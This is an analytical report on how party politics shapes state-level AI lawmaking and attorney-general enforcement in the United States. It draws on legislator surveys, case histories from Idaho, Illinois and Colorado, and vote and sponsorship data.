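# Party politics and the enforcement of AI safety in American states

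## How states police AI harms

States do most of the enforcement of rules on AI harms in the United States. Congress has passed no general AI law, while the states passed roughly 100 AI measures in 2025 and, according to the New York University tally in Moore's *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (2026), about 109 in 2026 by mid-July. The usual enforcer is the state attorney general, and most attorneys general are elected on a party ticket. This raises two questions. Have particular AI harms become one party's issue? And if people suspect that an attorney general is acting for political advantage, do they take the enforcement less seriously, or undo it sooner?

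### The office and its politics

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who advises state agencies, represents the state in court and sues companies on the public's behalf. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the officials' nonpartisan forum. Governors appoint the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. In Maine the legislature chooses by secret ballot, and in Tennessee the state supreme court chooses. *The Use and Misuse of Consumer Protection Enforcement Authority* (Horton, 2025) finds that only the governors of Alaska and Wyoming can also fire the attorney general at will.

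Almost all state attorneys general can decide what to investigate, whom to sue and when to stop without asking the governor. The legislature can trim the office's powers by statute. In 2023, Indiana's barred the attorney general from paying outside lawyers a share of the winnings. Such fights tend to get worse when the attorney general and the legislative majority come from different parties, according to MultiState's *AG 101*, a guide to the office. Voters are the other check, but Horton doubts that they understand the job well enough to use it. Horton points out that in all ten states with an attorney general race in 2024, fewer people voted in it than for president. But the gap ranged only from about 2 percent in North Carolina to about 6 percent in Vermont, which seems like thin support.

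Each party has a national association that raises money for attorney general races. Republican groups took in a record $29 million in 2025 and Democratic ones $28 million, twice their usual sum at that stage, according to the Associated Press's *Big money flows into state attorney general races* (2026). Donors are attracted partly by the offices that winners go on to hold. Ten sitting governors were first elected governor as their terms as attorney general ended, and at least six attorneys general were running for governor in 2026. Provost (2010), in *When is AG Short for Aspiring Governor?*, found that attorneys general who are active in multistate lawsuits are also likely to run for higher office. This may be because ambitious people seek out big cases or because working on big cases makes people ambitious.

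AI companies now donate to the two associations. Moore counts more than $2 million from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and other AI developers since the start of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon each gave equal amounts to both associations. Elon Musk's company xAI gave the Democratic association $25,000 in May, while the company was suing California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, and his office was investigating it. Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new political entity with links to the industry bought advertising in the state's Democratic primary for attorney general. Matching gifts look more like insurance than a preference for one party, and Moore does not tie any dropped case to a donation. But the gifts create a second possible suspicion, that an attorney general is going easy on a donor.

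### From a complaint to a settlement

The main legal tools are state consumer protection statutes, which predate chatbots. Congress banned unfair and deceptive business practices in 1914. A model law for the states followed in 1967, and Horton describes how the states then adopted their own versions of it. The Texas statute outlaws "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in "any trade or commerce". That wording covers how a company treats its customers, whatever it sells, so the statute applies to chatbots.

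States can challenge AI harms on two main grounds, deception and unfairness. A company deceives people if it advertises a chatbot as safe for children while knowing that it is not. A practice can be unfair because of the injury it does, even if nobody lied. Kentucky's January 2026 suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, the first by a state, rests on the state's unfair-practices statute and data privacy law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). The same approach also works outside chatbots. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) cites a $2.5 million settlement between Massachusetts and a student loan lender over its use of AI and other violations.

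Wording this broad lets an attorney general act without waiting for a legislature, and it leaves a lot to his or her judgment. The same sentence of a statute could be the basis for a suit over a chatbot that endangers children and a suit over one that the seller falsely called politically neutral.

Suppose a parent complains to the state that a companion chatbot, an AI system that imitates a continuing human relationship, has been discussing self-harm with their thirteen-year-old. The app's description says it is suitable for teenagers. The complaint goes to the state's consumer protection division. In 2018 these divisions ranged from two people to 45, according to *Consumer Protection*, Stempson's (2018) chapter in NAAG's handbook. The division can't pursue every complaint. Stempson says it may consider how many consumers the practice affects, how badly it affects them, whether they are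 vulnerable, what the case would do for the law, and whether the publicity would educate the public. Staff also have to consider the attorney general's priorities. Publicity and those priorities are therefore ordinary parts of choosing a case, and evidence of them in a case file does not prove abuse.

If the division goes ahead, it can send the company an investigative demand, a formal order to hand over documents or answers before any lawsuit is filed. According to Horton, the attorney general needs only a reasonable suspicion of a violation, or a reasonable belief that an investigation would serve the public interest. The division can also send demands to third parties who may have information. Courts interpret "relevant" broadly when deciding what a demand can cover. In 1985 a Delaware court upheld a demand for all documents that a business had used in selling or advertising products in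 the state. Courts do sometimes reject demands, as Tennessee's supreme court did in 1981 because the attorney general had not stated what matter was under investigation.

At this point the attorney general may already have held a press conference, but nobody has proved any wrongdoing. A demand alone is weak evidence that a company broke the law or is the target of a political vendetta, because the bar for issuing one is low and is the same for every company.

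The state and the company then mostly bargain. Horton notes that attorneys general rarely need a final verdict to get what they want, since companies often fear that a trial would be more expensive and hurt their reputation more than a deal. The two sides can sign an assurance of voluntary compliance without the state filing a complaint. If the company later breaks its promise, the breach typically counts as enough evidence of a violation unless the company can rebut it. Alternatively, they can agree to a consent decree, for which the state does file a complaint, often on the same day. A company that breaks the decree risks contempt of court. Either kind of deal may require the company to change its product, refund customers or pay the state.

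If there is no deal, the state sues and a court eventually decides whether the chatbot company deceived or injured anyone, though few cases get that far. A judgment is the clearest answer to a charge of political motive, because someone other than the attorney general has looked at the evidence.

### Other states, private suits and federal law

A multistate action is a letter, investigation or set of lawsuits that several attorneys general coordinate. A few lead states and an executive committee do most of the work, and the rest participate. The largest ended in 1998, when 46 states settled with the tobacco industry for payments that have passed $200 billion, according to NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*. A more typical one began in 2017, after the credit reporting company Equifax announced a breach of nearly 150 million people's data. A joint investigation by the states found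 that Equifax had known of a critical flaw in its software and failed to fix it. Fifty attorneys general then settled for a $425 million fund for consumers, $175 million for the states and changes to the company's security. No state has to stay in the group, and North Carolina settled alone with the vaping company JUUL while a multistate investigation was still running, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*.

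Bipartisan coalitions of attorneys general are harder to dismiss as partisan, but lawyers who advise companies disagree about whether they will keep forming. Gibson Dunn tells clients in *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) to plan for separate Democratic and Republican coalitions, both often aggressive. Swain Wood of WilmerHale expects more bipartisan coalitions, particularly on economic issues, according to NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026). The record for 2025 partly supports both views. Weaver and colleagues report bipartisan letters on chatbots and deepfakes with more than 40 signers each, as well as more than 60 suits by Democratic attorneys general against the Trump administration.

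State legislatures pass the newer, AI-specific laws. A party with a trifecta, meaning the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, can usually pass a law without the other party's votes. Some laws include a private right of action, which lets injured people, and not only the state, sue. Under such a law, the family in the example could sue no matter who the attorney general was.

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. The Great American AI Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would bar states for three years from enforcing their own laws on the most powerful models, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 also created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Attorneys general from both parties have resisted. In November 2025, 36 of them signed a letter to Congress opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. The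 signers were 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents from the territories, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*.

### Three meanings of partisan sorting

Partisan sorting is the process by which a harm, a remedy or an enforcement method becomes associated with one party. The claim that AI enforcement has become partisan can mean at least three different things, and each requires different evidence.

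The parties may disagree about whether something is a harm at all. One party's officials might see a hiring program that screens out older applicants as unlawful bias, while the other's might see the law against it as a way of forcing left-wing views on software. Such disagreement produces opposing votes on the same bill or opposing briefs in the same case. Weaver and colleagues give a clear example from outside AI. In June 2025, 22 Democratic attorneys general signed a brief against the deployment of National Guard troops to California, and 26 Republican attorneys general joined a brief on the other side.

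Each party may own different AI harms, in the sense that it raises them often and its voters trust it to handle them, while neither party denies that the other's problems are real. If Republicans brought nearly every case about political bias in chatbots and Democrats nearly every case about biased lending software, a count of cases would look very partisan, yet a bill on either subject might pass with votes from both parties. Ownership affects who introduces bills and brings cases, so sponsorship and case filings are better evidence of it than final votes.

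Finally, the parties may agree on the harm but want different remedies. Laura VanDruff, a lawyer at Kelley Drye, told Bloomberg Government that state legislatures were reaching consensus on the need for more chatbot protections but not on the best way to provide them. The parties could easily split over remedies, for instance over whether families should be able to sue, though VanDruff was not talking about parties. This kind of split is especially hard to see in vote counts, because a legislator who opposes a child safety bill over its private right of action casts the same "no" as one who thinks chatbots are harmless. Telling them apart requires the text of rival bills or the legislators' own explanations.

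### Credibility and durability

An enforcement action is credible to the extent that the public, companies and courts accept it as a response to a real violation. These groups can disagree, so each needs its own measure. Polls measure how much the public trusts the enforcer, and experiments can test whether changing only the attorney general's party or apparent motive changes people's opinions. Researchers can judge a court's view by whether it enforces an investigative demand, lets a suit proceed, or blocks it as retaliation.

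Companies' motives are the hardest to infer. A company that settles may accept that it broke the law, or it may just want the bad press to stop. Quick changes to a product are slightly better evidence of its motives, but a company can make those to stop bad press too.

Perceived political motive is an observer's belief that an official acts for party or electoral advantage rather than because someone broke the law. Whether that belief lowers credibility needs to be tested, since a voter could think an attorney general is grandstanding and also think the company is guilty. In the Associated Press's *They're a path to becoming governor* (2024), James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine who teaches about the office at Harvard, warned that an attorney general who "acts like a congressman" will lose "the deference from judges and the bar" that the office deserves. This is an informed prediction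 that could be checked against court rulings.

Durability means that a law or case survives a change of officeholder, a legal challenge, amendment or federal override. Public records show most of this, including whether the legislature has repealed, weakened or delayed a law and whether a court or Congress has blocked it. A case's docket shows whether a new attorney general dropped it or a judge dismissed it. The reason a law or case ended also matters. A suit that ends in a consent decree has succeeded, and federal preemption can block a law even if no one doubts the motives behind it.

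Votes and sponsorship are only indirect evidence of how long a law will last. One can reasonably guess that a bipartisan law will outlast one passed on a party-line vote, but that guess has to be checked against what happens to the laws later. A law can also last without being widely trusted, since one that half the state distrusts can remain in force for decades if the party that passed it keeps winning.

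Elections are the most direct way for suspicion of an attorney general's cases to lead to their reversal. Rodney Glassman, a Republican candidate for attorney general of Arizona in 2026, called the Democratic incumbent's lawsuits against the Trump administration "clickbait" and promised to withdraw them, according to the Associated Press. He lost the primary, so the promise was never tested. A larger test will follow the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won the attorney general's office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to NPR. In Texas, the outgoing Republican, Ken Paxton, had opened an investigation of Character.AI and Meta's chatbot platform, and his Democratic successor, Nathan Johnson, will be free to continue or drop what remains of it.

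## How an AI problem becomes a party issue: surveys and case histories of legislators

State legislators were voting on AI before either party had a settled position on it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied those early years, 2019 to 2022, to learn how a new problem becomes a party issue. They surveyed legislators and traced the debates behind five AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

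### Four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues argue that four things can set off a party split, one of which is how people define the problem. If a legislator describes hiring software as a machine that secretly judges applicants, members of both parties may be uneasy about it. If she describes it as a new source of racial discrimination, her colleagues will probably fall back on positions they already hold about race and the law.

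Whether an AI problem becomes a party issue also depends on the policy tool and the stakeholders, meaning the people and groups who lobby and testify. A duty to notify applicants places little burden on employers, while formal regulation revives the old argument over the size of government. Both parties may listen to a computer scientist, but when insurers fight civil rights groups, legislators know which side their party usually takes.

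The remaining trigger is the existing policy field, or "subsystem", that a bill falls under. A field such as criminal justice has its own interest groups, favored solutions and habits of argument. The parties can split over a bill about police software because they already disagree about policing.

Because AI touches so many fields, a bill's supporters have some choice about which field to present it under. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping. For example, a sponsor who fears a fight over policing could present a police software bill as one about government's use of technology in general. A subsystem shopper can stay in the same legislature, whereas in venue shopping advocates look for a friendlier institution, such as a court instead of a legislature.

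### What legislators told the researchers

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent, which the researchers call typical. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all legislators. No one took part from California or Texas, where the attorneys general have since been active in dealing with AI companies.

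The parties agreed on several questions. Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference by party. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans picked the one that described AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. Seventy percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported privacy legislation.

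Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what government should do. Formal regulation was favored by 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans. Another 53 percent of Republicans wanted government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8 percent would have let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of building government's own AI expertise. Many of the Republicans who wanted to start regulating now therefore probably wanted light regulation.

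Their answers also depended on how AI was used. Among Democrats, 51 percent thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. For autonomous weapons the figures were 65 and 29 percent. But the parties were close on self-driving cars (28 and 31 percent) and on the algorithms that recommend news, products and social media posts (53 and 48 percent).

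In ranking whom to listen to, Republicans placed private companies much higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups.

These figures come from roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap of less than about 18 points on an evenly divided question would usually not be statistically significant. The gaps over formal regulation and policing are big enough to take seriously. The evidence of agreement is weaker, since the survey could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. The 2 percent who answered may also have been unusually interested in AI.

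### Idaho drops a bias test

Idaho courts used pretrial risk assessment tools, which score how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit another crime. A high score can lead to higher bail. In February 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican representative, and Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democratic senator, introduced a bill to regulate the tools, according to KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*.

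As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) banned any pretrial risk assessment tool until formal testing showed that it was "free of bias". The tool had to predict equally well for people in legally protected groups and for everyone else, with balanced error rates. The bill also let the public inspect the records used to build the tools and barred builders from claiming trade secrets to keep those records out of a criminal case.

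The bias test met opposition in committee. Representative Hartgen said the tools did not consider race or nationality. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defense lawyers, argued that the existing bail system was the real injustice and that the bill would get in the way of replacing it. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, had helped draft the bill and spoke for it. The insurers stood to lose business if software helped judges release more people without bail. Clayton urged legislators to require transparency even if they could not agree about racial bias, and Chaney took up the same argument.

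The House then removed the bias test and passed the bill 66 to 2. After further amendments, it passed the Senate 33 to 0 and the House again 60 to 0, according to the Idaho Legislature. Some of the changes strengthened the bill. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019) extended the bar on trade secret claims to civil cases and gave defendants a right to see the calculations behind their own scores.

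Jacobson and colleagues conclude that both sides could accept transparency, but not fairness, as a definition of the problem. Chaney (2019), in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, gave a more practical reason. Users of the tools more or less admitted that they could not show the tools were free of bias, so the test would have eliminated the tools, which Chaney did not want. Yet according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, he had also said that he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones. His motives are unclear, but neither explanation has much to do with party.

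Idaho is poor evidence that talk of racial bias splits the parties. A Republican and a Democrat together made racial bias their opening argument, and the organized opposition came from defense lawyers. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) supported the bill because of racial bias. In *House Bill 118*, Haunschild (2019) rated the bill favorably for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, because it gave the public access to the algorithms. Idaho does show that a sponsor can win over opponents by dropping the demand they object to most.

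### Illinois moves from notice to reporting

Illinois passed a law in 2019 requiring employers to get job applicants' consent before using AI to analyze their recorded video interviews. Employers also had to tell applicants about the AI and explain how it worked. Representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered their support. On the House floor, Representative Davidsmeyer, a Republican, called it a good "personal protection bill". The Senate dropped a requirement that notice and consent be in writing, then passed the bill 58 to 0, and the House agreed 115 to 0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019).

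One Democrat, Representative Flowers, worried that notice alone would do nothing about racial discrimination and would give employers cover to use the software. Jacobson and colleagues take this concern seriously and suggest that such votes can reflect a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak law as a first step and Republicans accept it to prevent a stronger one.

The next step was a 2021 bill that required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied solely on AI to decide who got an in-person interview. The state would check the data for signs of racial bias. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the bill in committee as "dipping our toe in the water". Other legislators saw it as an unacceptable burden on small businesses.

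The bill passed the House 112 to 5 and the Senate 43 to 11, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 53* (2021). FastDemocracy's *Video Interview Demographic* (2021) shows that Davidsmeyer was one of the five. The 11 Republicans who voted against the bill in the Senate were most of the party's 18 members there. Jacobson and colleagues describe the opposition in both chambers as a small block of Republicans, but that is true only of the House, where the party held 45 seats.

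Of the case histories, this one best shows an issue becoming more partisan, because the state, the software and the main sponsor all stayed the same. But between 2019 and 2021 the problem changed from secrecy to racial bias, and the remedy changed from notice to reporting. Either change could have lost the Republican senators' support, and their effects can't be separated in this case.

### Colorado splits over insurers, less so over cameras

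Colorado's 2021 law barred insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other traits. It also required insurers to test their systems and report the results. Business and advocacy groups took their traditional sides. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified.

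Jacobson and colleagues classify the result as a straight party-line vote, which is nearly right. The House vote was 41 to 23. The bill first passed the Senate 21 to 14, when Democrats held 20 seats, so at least one Republican must have voted for it. They also describe the law's testing and reporting duties as coming "without enforcement", which understates the state's powers. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), the state's insurance commissioner may investigate how insurers use such data and rely on what insurers hand over in legal action. Republicans were therefore voting on a fairly strong enforcement tool as well as a bill about discrimination.

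The following year the same legislature took up facial recognition, and more Republicans supported restrictions. Six academics testified or submitted testimony, all in favor of restrictions. The only two opposing witnesses represented the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, which sells the technology and had little lobbying experience. A representative of the state's police chiefs encouraged a pause on new purchases until there were rules.

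Seven of the 15 Republican senators opposed the bill. The party's Senate leader, Chris Holbert, wanted it to go further and said he opposed facial recognition "ever being used in public schools", as The Denver Gazette (2022) reported. A count of party votes would misclassify him as an opponent of regulation. The divide later narrowed but did not disappear. A House committee approved the bill 9 to 2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2022), but two days later the Legislative Council, a joint committee, advanced it by only 10 to 7, according to another *Vote Summary* (2022).

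Jacobson and colleagues attribute the difference between the two years partly to the academics and partly to subsystem shopping. By covering schools as well as police, the sponsors kept the bill from becoming another fight over criminal justice. The details of the law may also have helped. Jacobson and colleagues describe a pause on new purchases by both police and schools, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022) describes a temporary ban on new contracts for schools only, and restrictions on use by other public agencies. A Republican who wants police to have the technology would find those restrictions easier to vote for than a pause on police purchases.

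A simpler explanation, that the votes depended on whom each bill regulated, fits the cases about as well. The Idaho law and Colorado's facial recognition law restrained government, while the two bills that most Republican senators opposed put new duties on private business. Republicans who distrust both government surveillance and business regulation would vote this way however the sponsors presented their bills.

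### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, report a larger pair of surveys from just after the legislators' survey. They questioned 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. However, the difference between the two parties' shifts was not statistically significant, and the two waves questioned different people. The results are therefore better evidence that support rose in both parties than that the parties converged.

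Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI's benefits and harms but differed much more about policy. For example, Democrats favored auditing hiring software for bias more than Republicans did, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale after adjusting for other characteristics. Stricter data privacy rules, however, had 80 percent support and no significant party difference.

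Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials and found much the same pattern as the survey of legislators: shared worry, agreement on privacy and a split over remedies. Local officials don't write state law, and these officials were answering about federal policies, but similar results from two groups are more convincing than the 129 replies from legislators alone.

### Weak points in the account

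The case histories cover only bills that became law. States considered about 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022 and enacted 19 measures specifically about AI. Six of those imposed regulations, and Jacobson and colleagues studied five of the six. A bill that splits the parties can pass where one party has a trifecta, as Democrats did in Colorado, but it will often fail where control is divided. Leaving out failed bills probably makes early AI policy look more bipartisan than it was. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe bills that failed because of a party split.

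Having four triggers and so few laws also makes any result easy to explain after the fact. Colorado's facial recognition bill involved policing, raised the issue of racial discrimination and imposed what Jacobson and colleagues class as hard regulation, so someone applying their account beforehand could reasonably have predicted a party-line vote. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the wider support to the witnesses and the inclusion of schools, but they give no rule for deciding which trigger matters more when the triggers imply different outcomes.

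The survey also predates ChatGPT by months, and its questions did not cover companion chatbots or politically slanted AI answers. Jacobson and colleagues think the conditions for cooperation have since worsened, partly because AI developers now lobby in a more coordinated way than Clearview did.

### What to expect for child safety and political bias

Child safety should divide the parties less than discrimination does. Protecting children isn't identified with either party, and legislators from both were similarly worried about recommendation algorithms, the survey item closest to a chatbot that keeps a teenager talking. Jacobson and colleagues also list the Protecting Kids on Social Media Act among federal bills with bipartisan support. If their account is right, bills that require a companion chatbot to disclose that it is a machine should pass almost unanimously, but bills with tougher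 remedies, such as mandatory audits or a private right of action, should get fewer Republican votes. If tough and mild child safety bills get equally broad support, the policy tool matters less than Jacobson and colleagues think.

Algorithmic discrimination should split the parties most reliably, which makes Colorado's much broader 2024 law on the subject a natural later test.

Party responses to complaints that chatbots are politically biased are harder to predict. A "woke AI" complaint accuses a company of favoring one side, so the issue is partisan from the start. That should lead Republicans to raise it far more often and Democrats to resist. But acting on the complaint means government intervening in a private company's product, which Republican legislators usually like less than Democrats do, so some Republicans might hold back. The Idaho case suggests an alternative: ask companies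 to disclose how they instruct their chatbots on political topics, and leave the question of bias to outside researchers. A bill like that could attract both parties.

All of this evidence concerns legislatures, where a sponsor needs other members' votes and so has a reason to avoid a party fight. An attorney general can open an investigation without a vote, and one who faces a contested primary may gain from framing the issue in partisan terms. Enforcement against a particular harm could therefore be more partisan than the laws on it.

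## Votes and sponsorship on state AI bills

Surveys record what the few legislators who reply are willing to say about their views. Roll calls cover nearly every member, and a yes vote commits the member to a specific law. Sponsorship is evidence of who cared enough about a problem to propose a bill. On AI, the sponsorship records look more partisan than the votes.

### Measuring a party split

The party-difference index is the gap between the share of Democrats and the share of Republicans voting yes. Suppose Democrats vote 40 to 0 for a bill and Republicans vote 20 to 10 against it. All of the Democrats and a third of the Republicans vote yes, so the index is 1.00 − 0.33 = 0.67. A pure party-line vote scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0.

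The index can be 0 even when legislators disagree strongly, because it measures only division between the parties. If half of each party votes yes, for example, the score is 0.

Members who don't vote are a bigger problem in practice. When an Assembly committee voted on SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, in July 2025, Democrats voted 10 to 0 with one not voting, and Republicans split 1 to 1 with two not voting, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 243* (2025). Among those who voted, the index is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. If non-voters count as withholding their support, the shares in favor are 10 of 11 Democrats and 1 of 4 Republicans, and the index rises to 0.66.

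The higher figure is arguably the better one for California, where a bill needs a majority of all members to pass, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. But a member can also miss a vote because of illness or a meeting. The index values in the rest of this section count only members who voted.

### The first AI votes, 2019 to 2022

The best historical baseline comes from Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*. They started from a list of state AI bills kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures and looked up the votes on final passage. They found 32 roll calls from 2019 to 2022, with over 1,700 individual votes. (Their regressions use 3,003 votes, of which 1,710 were on consumer protection bills, so the smaller total may cover only those.)

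Parinandi and colleagues first compared AI votes with votes on all other subjects, using an older measure of party voting that is not on the same scale as the party-difference index. Early AI votes divided the parties less than the average vote did, but by 2022 they divided them more. Party division grew faster on AI than on other subjects, though the estimate is only just statistically significant and depends on those 32 roll calls. Parinandi and colleagues say they have no strong theory of why this happened.

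One possible reason votes on AI bills became more partisan is that the mix of bills changed. Seven of the 14 bills listed from 2019 concern consumer protection, compared with six of the seven from 2022, and consumer protection bills were the ones that split the parties. That shift could have made the average vote more partisan even if no legislator changed their mind.

Two people sorted the bills by reading each one independently and then meeting to settle the unclear cases. They classed a bill as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI, banned its use for illegal discrimination, or promoted equal opportunity. Colorado's facial recognition bill met this definition, but a Utah bill to set up AI partnerships between universities and businesses did not.

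Among legislators with the same ideology score, being a Republican lowered the estimated chance of voting yes on a consumer protection bill by about 16 points, from 99.8 percent to 84 percent. More conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, so the raw gap between the parties was probably wider. Even so, a Republican who votes yes 84 percent of the time is not generally opposed to AI regulation. The remaining bills, which mostly concerned economic development, showed no clear party gap.

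That figure mostly reflects how Republicans in the minority vote on bills that Democrats have allowed to reach the floor, because 17 of the 18 bills classed as consumer protection came from states where Democrats controlled both chambers. The other came from Idaho. Minority members have reasons to vote no that have little to do with AI, such as denying the majority a bipartisan success. These votes can't show whether Republicans would oppose the same protections if their own leaders proposed them.

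The category also mixes harms that should be analyzed separately. It includes Colorado's 2021 law against discrimination by insurers and California's 2022 design code for online services that children use. A gap between the parties' votes across the whole category could come entirely from discrimination bills, even if the parties voted together on bills about children.

### Who introduces AI bills

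Democrats introduce about twice as many AI bills as Republicans. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, counted 260 bills from the 2025 sessions, using the Brookings Institution's tracking up to June 27. Democrats introduced 173 and Republicans 84, and only three, in Minnesota, New Jersey and Tennessee, were bipartisan.

Republicans hold more than half of all state legislative seats, so the imbalance is even larger per legislator. Democrats introduced roughly two and a half times as many AI bills per member as Republicans did. But New York introduced more AI bills than any other state, and a few Democratic legislatures with many such bills could account for much of the difference.

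Dawson and colleagues found that sweeping bills that placed strict duties on AI developers or businesses came mostly from Democrats in states such as California, New York and New Jersey. Republican bills more often banned a particular harmful use or promoted innovation. Members of both parties took an interest in election deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

A state's wealth and the age of its population matter too. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examines combinations of traits among states that introduced many or few AI bills. Two combinations were associated with many bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and high income with a Democratic governor. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both. The method can identify what active states have in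 common, but it can't measure how much of their activity is due to party when the same six states are young, rich and Democratic.

Parinandi and colleagues similarly found that, in the earlier years, states that voted more heavily for Donald Trump were less likely to introduce AI bills. They also found that legislatures introduced and passed fewer AI measures when unemployment was high. They guess that legislators did not want to seem inattentive to jobs.

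Introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort, and most bills go nowhere. Only 22 of the 260 in Dawson and colleagues' count had passed. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), a follow-up by Denford, Dawson and colleagues with data to October 2025, found that 44 of 114 bills on responsible governance (38.6 percent) had passed. The rate was 15.5 percent for bills on transparency and trust, and lower still for bills protecting individuals. Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills pass because they set up institutions and provoke little ideological resistance. That explanation would fit the gap Parinandi and colleagues found between consumer protection and other bills.

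Democrats' lead in introducing AI bills mostly disappears when enacted laws are counted. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026) reports that by July 1, 2026, about 69 percent of states with a Democratic trifecta and 61 percent of those with a Republican one had enacted at least one AI law that year. The gap would have closed if a couple more Republican states had enacted one. This comparison is crude because it treats a state with one narrow deepfake law the same as a state with a long code for AI developers, but it suggests that counting introduced bills exaggerates the Democratic lead in AI lawmaking.

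These totals depend on what the tracker counts as an AI bill. Brookings counted 22 AI bills passed by late June 2025, while New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs, counted 121 AI laws enacted by the start of July. A few days' delay can't explain a difference that large. The party shares are probably safer to use than the totals, but they may also depend on which bills a tracker leaves out.

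### Same topics, separate sponsors

At the end of 2025, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) described "deepening partisanship" in technology policy and expected the divide between red and blue states to grow. In the NYU center's *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, they found that the parties favored different subjects and pursued different goals even when they worked on the same subject.

Seven months later, Brennen reported that the parties agreed more on what to regulate. Companion chatbots are the clearest case. In 2025, only California and New York, both under Democratic control, enacted laws on them. In 2026, six states with Democratic trifectas and eight with Republican trifectas enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar. Brennen sees the same pattern in laws on AI and mental health, professional licensing and nonconsensual intimate images. Iowa and Washington both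 restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Nebraska and Connecticut both regulated prices that AI adjusts for different customers or times.

Yet legislators from different parties were no more likely to sponsor bills together. Sponsors from both parties backed 32 percent of the AI laws enacted in 2025 and 31 percent of those enacted by July 2026. Counting only primary sponsors, who take the lead on a bill, the shares were 11 percent and 7 percent. That drop probably means little, since 7 percent of the 109 laws enacted by July is only about eight.

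These findings are compatible because in most states, one party holds a trifecta, controlling both the legislature and the governorship. All 14 of the 2026 chatbot laws came from trifecta states, six Democratic and eight Republican. The majority party there has little need for a minority sponsor and some reason to keep the credit. If each party had sponsored its laws alone, none would have had joint sponsorship, even though both parties had acted on the same harm.

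The overlap in topics is the more useful evidence on partisan sorting because it shows what legislators do when they are in charge, which the votes of 2019 to 2022 did not show. Republicans who control a legislature pass protections against chatbots, though they are more likely than Democrats to include strict age checks and parental oversight.

Federal policy may explain some of the overlap. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws listed child safety among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states, so a Republican legislator could propose a chatbot bill for children without defying the president. Brennen thinks both parties would have taken up the subject anyway and that the order may only have made it politically safer. In that case, the overlap could shrink if the administration changed its position.

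Bills on other subjects have advanced only in states controlled by one party. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. By July 2026, only Illinois, which Democrats also control, was close to following them.

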